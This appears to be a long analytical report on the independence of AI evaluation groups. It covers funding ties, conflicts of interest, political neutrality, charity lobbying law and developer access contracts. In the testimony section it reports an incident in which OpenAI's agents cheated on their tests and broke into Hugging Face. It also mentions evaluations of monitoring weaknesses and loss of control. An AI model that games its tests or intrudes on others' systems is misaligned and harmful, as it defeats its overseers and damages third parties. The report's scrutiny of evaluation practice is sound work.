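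A contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and had not named the company. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

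Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. Epoch held back the solutions to a set of 50 so that it could test OpenAI's models on problems the company didn't have the answers to. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent, but this doesn't prove misuse, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing for its own test, and the set of problems had changed.

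The mathematicians had nonetheless lost the chance to refuse, and readers of the December result did not know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen much of it. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have insisted on the right to tell its contributors. When Epoch released a harder set of problems in July 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had funded that set too, and it withheld 20 of the problems from the company. A rule like FAR.AI's, which requires papers to acknowledge paid work, would have required the first version of the FrontierMath paper to disclose the connection. Such a rule is useful only if the organisation also turns down contracts that forbid the disclosure.

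### Evidence from drug studies and pollution audits

Nobody has measured how payment affects AI evaluations, but medicine has much more evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the health research network Cochrane, collected 75 papers that had compared drug and medical-device studies by sponsor. Studies with industry sponsors were 27 per cent more likely to report that the treatment worked and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The data on side effects were too sparse to show whether sponsorship mattered.

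The industry studies did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment), so careless methods don't explain the difference. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sponsor can also get a good result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. This doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the whole gap, because companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to succeed.

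AI evaluators make similar choices. Someone testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack has to decide which attacks to try, how many hours to spend trying to get the model to succeed, and whether to count a partial success as a warning sign or a failure. A paid evaluator could make each choice slightly in the company's favour without reporting anything false, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the bias.

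The strongest causal evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an audit each year. Ordinarily, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the ordinary rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors could earn more by being accurate.

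Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants in that group then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people.

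The researchers changed the assignment, the fee and the checking together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that an assessor may report what the client wants when the client hires the assessor and nobody repeats the measurements. There is no obvious reason AI companies and their evaluators would be immune.

Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy for AI. A second technician can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but there is no comparable way to check an estimate of the risk that a model escapes human control. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to distribute among many auditors. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few groups able to assess them, so random assignment would often send the same people to the same company. Audits were mandatory for the plants, while most outside testing of AI models still depends on the developer's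 agreement.

Another difference is that AI evaluators can have reasons to exaggerate risks. Some of their donors already believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and frightening results may help a nonprofit raise money from them. Nobody who paid Gujarat's auditors wanted them to find high emissions. Having someone other than the companies pay evaluators would not remove this source of bias, though repeating the tests could reveal it.

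Refusing a fee, as METR does, changes only part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The developer no longer pays the assessor, but it still chooses the assessor and decides whether to invite them back.

### The ties that remain without a fee

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the company controls the terms whether it pays the evaluator or merely invites it. Payment gives the evaluator a conflict of interest, and even without payment the company can limit what the evaluator sees and reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, from October 2026, mentions a similar concern among other researchers that the leading companies could influence reviews by controlling access and restricting publication.

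Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, but OpenAI covers computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. The two also intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. A harsh report on the pilot could put that at risk, even if nobody at OpenAI says so. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how that affected its conclusions, which at least makes any retaliation during the pilot visible.

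OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it may screen them for conflicts of interest. Companies have a legitimate reason to check who will see their secrets. But this lets the company being assessed help decide which outsiders are impartial enough to assess it, and a company might describe a well-informed critic as having a conflict of interest.

Free tokens create a milder dependence. A company that wants an outsider to test its model has to let the outsider run it, and charging for that would be odd. But several developers also gave METR free access for research when it was not evaluating a particular model. METR could have bought that access like any other customer, so it was closer to an ordinary gift, and losing it after a critical report would cost METR money.

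#### People who change sides

Most people who understand frontier models well have worked at a company that builds them. METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Former employees don't necessarily favour the company they left. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes recalled that she had been one of the most openly critical employees at OpenAI and left partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. But someone who might want to return to a company has an incentive to stay on good terms with it, particularly when the company can offer shares and the nonprofit cannot.

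The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. One question on its checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question covers only employment during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no".

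One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on an assessment of the company. The checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed the job talks, so readers could take them into account. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. None of these cases is evidence that anyone softened a finding.

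The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar period in AEF-1 would cover recent jobs and consulting. Negotiations over a future job need a separate question, and disclosing them is probably not enough. Someone negotiating a salary with a company should not judge that company at the same time, and an organisation of METR's size could usually find a colleague to take over.

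Shares can also create a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time, so an evaluator may own part of a former employer without wanting to. Apollo's rule keeps that person off evaluations of the company. Shares held by relatives are harder to cover. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch that arrangement.

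Investment by a competitor can also bias an assessor against a company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let members of their medical guideline panels who have ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations affected. AI assessors could likewise let someone with such ties explain a technical point but not decide the report's conclusions.

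#### Friends and shared offices

METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some company staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR for its candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for auditors.

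The accounting profession can enforce such a standard because a large firm has thousands of other auditors to send. AI safety began as a small community concentrated around San Francisco, and a strict ban on friendships with company staff would exclude many of the people best able to find a flaw in a company's argument. METR could still keep anyone with a close friend or partner at a company off the team that assesses it, and could even more easily move out of a shared office.

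METR's published work gives some reason for confidence that an assessor with ties to a company can still criticise it in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised its analytical rigour. But a single critical review can't show whether an assessor with no ties would have been harsher. The only way to find out would be to have such an assessor examine the same evidence separately.

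### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving had close personal ties to Anthropic's founders before the company existed. In 2017, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it granted OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. That year, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures about relationships. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Dario is chief executive.

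Karnofsky disclosed that his wife owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, where he now works. When he left for a policy job in 2024, he wrote that the foundation would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, given his marriage. When asked about the shares, he said his wife did not plan to sell all of them, partly because they carried important voting rights.

The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has himself invested in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. All three are important donors to AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes, as cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes estimated the stake at $500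 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May 2026, 0.8 per cent would be worth about $7.7 billion.

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued that these ties had corrupted METR. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Coefficient, that Coefficient supports METR, and that METR gives Anthropic suspiciously positive reviews. His post on X drew nearly 5 million views. Protos did not check the claim. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic.

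Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Coefficient is legally separate from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures.

Bass's argument is weakest when applied to METR. Coefficient doesn't appear on METR's list of supporters, and although the list is incomplete, Bass would need other evidence that Coefficient is a donor. METR also criticised Anthropic's risk report, which doesn't fit his account of favourable reviews. Tallinn is a more direct connection, because his fund recommended a grant to METR in 2025, but METR raises far more from other sources. Epoch AI depends much more on Coefficient, its dominant donor, and also measures and compares Anthropic's models, so a critic worried about Coefficient's influence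 has more reason to start with Epoch.

Moskovitz and Berger answer the charge of private profit, but the institutional interest remains, because a couple whose charities own valuable Anthropic shares can give more away if the price rises. Bak-Coleman thinks the structure is the problem, whatever the intentions of the people in it. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move among all of them. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine how they would react to the same pattern involving BP and Shell.

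The comparison is fair as a test of public trust, but weaker as evidence of bias in what the donors fund. Moskovitz is also a large donor to MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would probably destroy much of Anthropic's value, so an investor trying to protect his shares would be unlikely to fund that campaign. Donors could still influence evaluators indirectly. An evaluator might avoid a dispute with Anthropic because it guesses, rightly or wrongly, that Coefficient's staff would disapprove.

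Selling the shares would end the financial conflict, though not the personal ones. As a smaller step, Coefficient could state the size of its main donors' holdings beside every grant to a group that assesses AI companies. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. The Forum could add a question about such stakes to its checklist, but evaluators could answer it fully only if their donors told them what they own.

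## Staying nonpartisan

An evaluator's political ties can bias its judgement as much as its financial ties. Kalkar and colleagues think political ties are harder to deal with. An evaluator can disclose a shareholding or withdraw from a case, but nobody has a reliable way to identify an ideological leaning or limit its effects. Many nonprofits in this field reassure readers by calling themselves nonpartisan, but they use the word in several ways.

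### What the word can mean

"Nonpartisan" can mean that an organisation backs no candidates for office, favours no party, or takes no positions on policy. A group can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might campaign for a law and work equally with Republicans and Democrats to pass it. A think tank that never mentions an election might publish only ideas that one party likes.

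The law requires every American charity to stay out of elections, so a charity's promise to do so adds no further commitment. The Center for AI Safety (2025) states in its terms of use that it is a 501(c)(3), the tax status that carries this requirement. It also lists promoting safety standards among its activities, so it doesn't claim to be neutral about policy.

The Center for AI Policy, a group in Washington, described itself as a "nonpartisan research organization" that worked through "policy development and advocacy". Advocacy involves taking positions on policy, so the description makes sense if "nonpartisan" means unaffiliated with a political party. IAPS also takes positions. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* promotes a memo on export controls for advanced chips, with a list of actions the US government could take now.

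METR comes closer to neutrality on policy. It describes its job as publishing evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make their own decisions. But it chose to study loss of control over AI because it considers the danger serious, and it does advise governments, mostly on matters close to its own research, such as how to test a model and what a developer should disclose.

These organisations have good reason to protect a reputation for fairness. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, in which 56 per cent of Americans said they would trust independent experts to develop rules for AI.

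### What US charity law allows

Congress banned charities from campaigning in 1954 and made no exception for small amounts. The ban covers donations, endorsements and statements in the organisation's name, though employees may give money and campaign as private citizens. A charity may hold a debate or publish a voter guide if it treats the candidates evenly.

Ordinary policy work becomes riskier near an election. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, considers whether a statement names a candidate, how close to the election it appears, and whether it addresses an issue the candidates disagree on. A charity can publish an analysis of a state AI law at any time. But if it sent voters a leaflet praising the law's author a week before the author was up for election, the IRS might well treat it as campaigning.

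Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and a charity may do some of it. By default, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, a phrase that Congress left vague. Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a spending limit instead by sending the IRS a short form. The limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its purposes in a year, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million on its purposes in a year may therefore spend $650,000 on lobbying.

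| Part of the year's spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8.5 million | 5% | $425,000 |
| Total: $10 million | | $650,000 |

The charity can use at most a quarter of this allowance, $162,500, to urge the public to contact legislators. If it exceeds either limit, it pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. It can lose its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeds one and a half times what the formula permits. The allowance stops growing at $1 million, when annual spending reaches $17 million, so a charity that spends $70 million a year can use only 1.4 per cent of it for lobbying.

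Much of what these nonprofits do in Washington doesn't count as lobbying under the formula. A conversation with a senator's staff counts only if the nonprofit expresses a view on specific legislation. Comments on an agency's proposed rules don't count. METR lists five replies to federal consultations between 2023 and 2025, four under President Biden and one under President Trump, and it could have sent them all without using any of its allowance. Technical advice to a committee is also exempt if the committee asks for it in writing, so invited testimony usually is too.

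Education is a charitable purpose, and an educational charity may argue for a conclusion if it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Distorted facts, inflammatory language and poorly supported conclusions count against it. A research report that meets this standard can recommend passing a bill without counting as lobbying, as long as it isn't distributed only to one side's supporters and doesn't urge readers to contact their legislators. The tax regulations call such a report "nonpartisan analysis", even if it takes a position.

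Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a heavy tax on any grant they earmark for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

### Separate advocacy arms and the British rule

A charity that wants to lobby more can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The sister organisation can lobby without limit and take part in elections, as long as electioneering isn't its main activity, but its donors can't deduct their gifts.

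The Center for AI Safety has an arm of this kind, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2024 the fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. The Center for Responsible Innovation, a charity, is similarly paired with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies. Founders Pledge's *Center for Responsible Innovation* credits the pair with leading a letter from more than 45 groups that asked Congress to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. It also notes that former members of Congress help lead the pair.

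The two organisations in such a pair need separate accounts, and employees who work for both have to record how they divide their time, because the charity can't subsidise work that charities may not do. But the same people may run both, so the separation protects the tax exemption better than it protects the research. If one person directs the studies and the lobbying, readers may reasonably wonder whether a study that hurt the campaign would be published. The separation would be stronger if the researchers had their own director and could publish without asking the lobbyists.

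Kalkar and colleagues propose another division of labour for bodies that assess AI systems under a law. The assessors would provide evidence, and legislators and regulators would decide which risks to regulate. An assessor with strong political views would then have fewer chances to act on them, though it would still choose how to interpret ambiguous results.

In England and Wales, a charity can't exist for a political purpose, such as changing the law. It may campaign for a change in the law that would advance its charitable purpose, as long as campaigning doesn't become the only thing it does over the long term. It may never support a party or a candidate. Britain has no formula for how much a charity may spend on campaigning, so the trustees, who govern the charity, have to judge how much is reasonable. The Charity Commission can investigate if they judge badly.

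### Testimony and private briefings

Two people who run evaluation groups testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The hearing was about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models and code. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, chaired the hearing, and Andy Kim of New Jersey was the senior Democrat.

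METR's president, Chris Painter, mostly described what had happened. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and that about 700 of those helped to attack Hugging Face. He added that the attack was only an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat on their tests.

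Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter urged the government and the companies to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. Several senators supported him, while Hawley kept returning to his own proposal to make developers pay for the damage their products do. Calling for more disclosure is a policy position, though a modest one, and more disclosure would also make METR's own research easier.

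Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, went further and recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and steps to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He called recent incidents "our warning shots". In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) thanked both Hawley and Kim for taking the issue seriously, so he was careful not to favour either party. But Apollo sells evaluations and a monitoring product, and a banner on its website advertises that product above his account of the hearing. He therefore has a commercial interest in some of what he recommended. His advice may still be right, but the senators would have had good reason to ask about that interest.

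Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, made no attempt to sound neutral. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their computing power on AI research and development. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, suggested cutting that share to about 10 per cent and called on the government to intervene. Because all three men sat on one panel and warned about the same incident, a viewer of the hearing could easily have mistaken METR for a campaign group.

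A witness also can't control what politicians do with the facts. Earlier in September Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI, citing METR and Redwood Research's assessment of the incident. He accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue after it knew that its agents were misbehaving, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the assessment had not determined when OpenAI found out. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, also used the assessment to criticise OpenAI. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the company that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for publishing the records. Hawley treated the assessors as authorities while Casar questioned how OpenAI had chosen them, but their disagreement wasn't partisan,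 since both were pressing OpenAI.

Experts on AI risk have testified under Democratic chairs too. In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, appeared before a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. She spoke for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). Accepting invitations from whichever party holds the chair is one of the easier ways for an organisation to show that it favours neither.

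Private briefings are harder to judge, because outsiders can't hear what the experts tell each side. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) reported plans for a briefing on 16 September, open to both parties. The planned speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. METR could speak at such an event without endorsing its host's views, but it would be wise to offer the same briefing to senators who oppose a ban.

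Both parties are divided on AI, which makes it easier to stay neutral between them. *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, in The Straits Times, reported that before the November midterm elections, Republican House speaker Mike Johnson warned against emergency regulation while another Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, called for a special session on AI. Democrats disagreed over Sanders's ban. At the September hearing, a senator from each party worried that slowing down would help China, while another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China would let AI agents run out of control. A group that wants stricter rules can find allies in both parties but still be at odds with the president, who has rejected nearly all such rules.

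### MIRI's move to advocacy

MIRI, whose mathematical research had aimed to make very capable AI systems safe, gave up neutrality on policy altogether. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy work and public communication would come before research. MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that only governments could prevent a catastrophe, by halting frontier development. In a plan published that May, MIRI said its communications aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down such development worldwide. The team working on the mathematical foundations of AI left to continue independently.

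MIRI then took its case to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says the book convinced Casar of the danger. He also quotes Soares's account of a visit to Washington after the Hugging Face incident. Soares had arranged to see one member of Congress, but about six came and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?"

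MIRI is still a 501(c)(3), so its lobbying is limited, but it can call for an international halt as often as it likes while no specific legislation exists. A treaty counts as legislation only once US representatives begin to negotiate it. If Soares asked a member of Congress to vote for a particular bill banning superintelligence, his time would count towards MIRI's lobbying limit.

MIRI's openness about what it wants helps readers judge its arguments. But it would be hard for MIRI to act as an impartial assessor of a company that it wants governments to stop. METR's caution about policy has practical value because a developer is more likely to show its unreleased models to an organisation that might report good news.

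### Accusations of political influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon selects people with technical knowledge, trains them and pays them while they work in a government office. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI risk was funding people who might help write AI rules. Horizon replied that it is nonpartisan, has no policy agenda and leaves the direction of its fellows' work to their supervisors in government.

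Horizon's reply addresses the charge that its donor controls the fellows, but not the effect of selection. A programme funded by people worried about catastrophe will probably attract applicants who share that worry, and it can influence the advice legislators hear without telling fellows what to say. On the other hand, congressional offices have few technical staff, and companies were also offering help. In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had helped to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that accepts a fellow from either programme should at least disclose who pays the salary.

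That month Politico also reported that RAND had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The House Science Committee was already concerned about government money going to research organisations. On 14 December its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and colleagues wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They had learned that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety without an open competition, and press reports named RAND as a likely recipient.

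The lawmakers also complained that many of the field's findings cited work from the same small community and had not faced proper outside review. RAND defended its independence and pointed to its rules on research quality. Those rules may protect a study's conclusions, but they don't address the complaint about competition, because an institution with excellent standards can still get a grant that others had no chance to seek. Members of both parties signed the letter, so it is hard to dismiss as a partisan attack.

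#### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared AI safety to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and large AI companies as bootleggers who want rules that small competitors can't afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation.

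Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had long preferred a national standard, and that the California law it supported, SB 53, exempted smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. The exemption applies to developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is good evidence that the law wasn't meant to crush start-ups, though it doesn't rule out that Anthropic benefits from regulation.

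Mowshowitz also replies that if the companies were spreading fear to win favourable rules, they would encourage employees to talk about extinction, whereas many employees feel they have to resign before they can speak freely. This is a fair point about the companies as employers, but their leaders could keep staff quiet and still want regulation that suits them. Kokotajlo proposes a more practical test. If the companies are sincere about slowing down, their progress towards automating AI research should slow measurably.

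Evaluators have an interest in laws that require outside testing, because those laws create work for them. During the debate over SB 1047, critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and testing. He gave up his stake in July 2024. Even a charity can gain contracts, staff and influence from a testing requirement, and it should disclose this when it argues for one.

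#### The charge of distraction

Researchers who study AI's present harms object that talk of extinction diverts attention from people AI already hurts. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this case in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, data taken without consent and the growing power of a few companies. They also thought stories of all-powerful machines made the companies' products sound more impressive than they were.

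Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of risk. The experiments didn't measure effects on legislators' time or foundations' budgets, which are more limited.

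There are signs of such an effect in legislation. Kalkar and colleagues find that current and proposed US measures on independent verification concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Mother Jones that threats to banks, schools and hospitals don't go through the same testing. But legislators might not have written stronger rules about these threats even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Requirements to report incidents and protect whistleblowers could help with both kinds of harm, and the two camps have often supported similar bills.

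#### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure, and OpenAI suspected that he was funding or coordinating its critics. NBC News found that at least seven groups had received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute, the youth-founded advocacy group Encode, the watchdog The Midas Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

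A sheriff's deputy served Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena at his home. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was supporting in California's legislature. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case and that it was reasonable to ask who was behind it. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation.

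OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk's money in its subpoenas, particularly where a group had intervened in the case, but it is much harder to see why it needed messages about a state bill that had little to do with its corporate structure. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Even a group with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the subpoena had made insurers unwilling to cover his organisation. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

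The demands didn't silence everyone. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### Election money in 2026

AI industry money went to both sides of the safety debate in the midterm congressional races. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It favours one light national framework over differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress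 who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The network is bipartisan, with a super PAC for each party, but it takes a side on AI policy. Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

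Charities can't give to either network, but their associates can. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lobbying partner of a charity called the Center for Responsible Innovation. Even if the Center keeps its accounts separate and obeys every rule, opponents of Public First will still have reason to distrust its research.

Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Brockman, fund opposing sides in the election, so a campaign could use an assessor's critical report on either company against candidates supported by that company or its president. METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October. On 22 October, less than two weeks before the election, it published a study that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. Delaying such work until after the vote would also be a political choice, because voters would know less. An assessor can reduce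 suspicion by announcing its publication dates in advance and applying the same standards to every company.

Employees' own donations are harder to handle. They are legal, and federal records name people who give a candidate or committee more than $200. A nonprofit that forbade them would restrict its staff's private political lives. But if everyone assessing OpenAI had donated to Public First's super PACs, many readers would trust the assessment less. METR decides whether a conflict of interest matters by considering whether it would reduce readers' trust in this way.

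## Testing companies' models: access, contracts and the right to publish

When a developer lets a nonprofit test an unreleased AI model, the developer chooses which version the nonprofit can test and for how long, and its contract usually controls what the nonprofit may publish. METR kept a dated record of one such test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025.

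### One test from start to finish

METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It tested for only two dangers: that AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold, and that a model could obtain and defend the resources it needs to run without human control. METR left out weapons, persuasion and other misuse. It also left out the risk that a model might sabotage its developer, because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with the company. METR had examined that risk for GPT-5 a few months earlier.

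On 4 November METR got access to an early *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model still in development. The next day OpenAI let METR read the model's *reasoning traces*, the notes a model writes while working through a problem, but did not guarantee that it wouldn't store the exchanges. METR sent OpenAI questions about the model the same day. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most important questions on the 10th. On the 11th OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one. A day later it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final one on the 19th.

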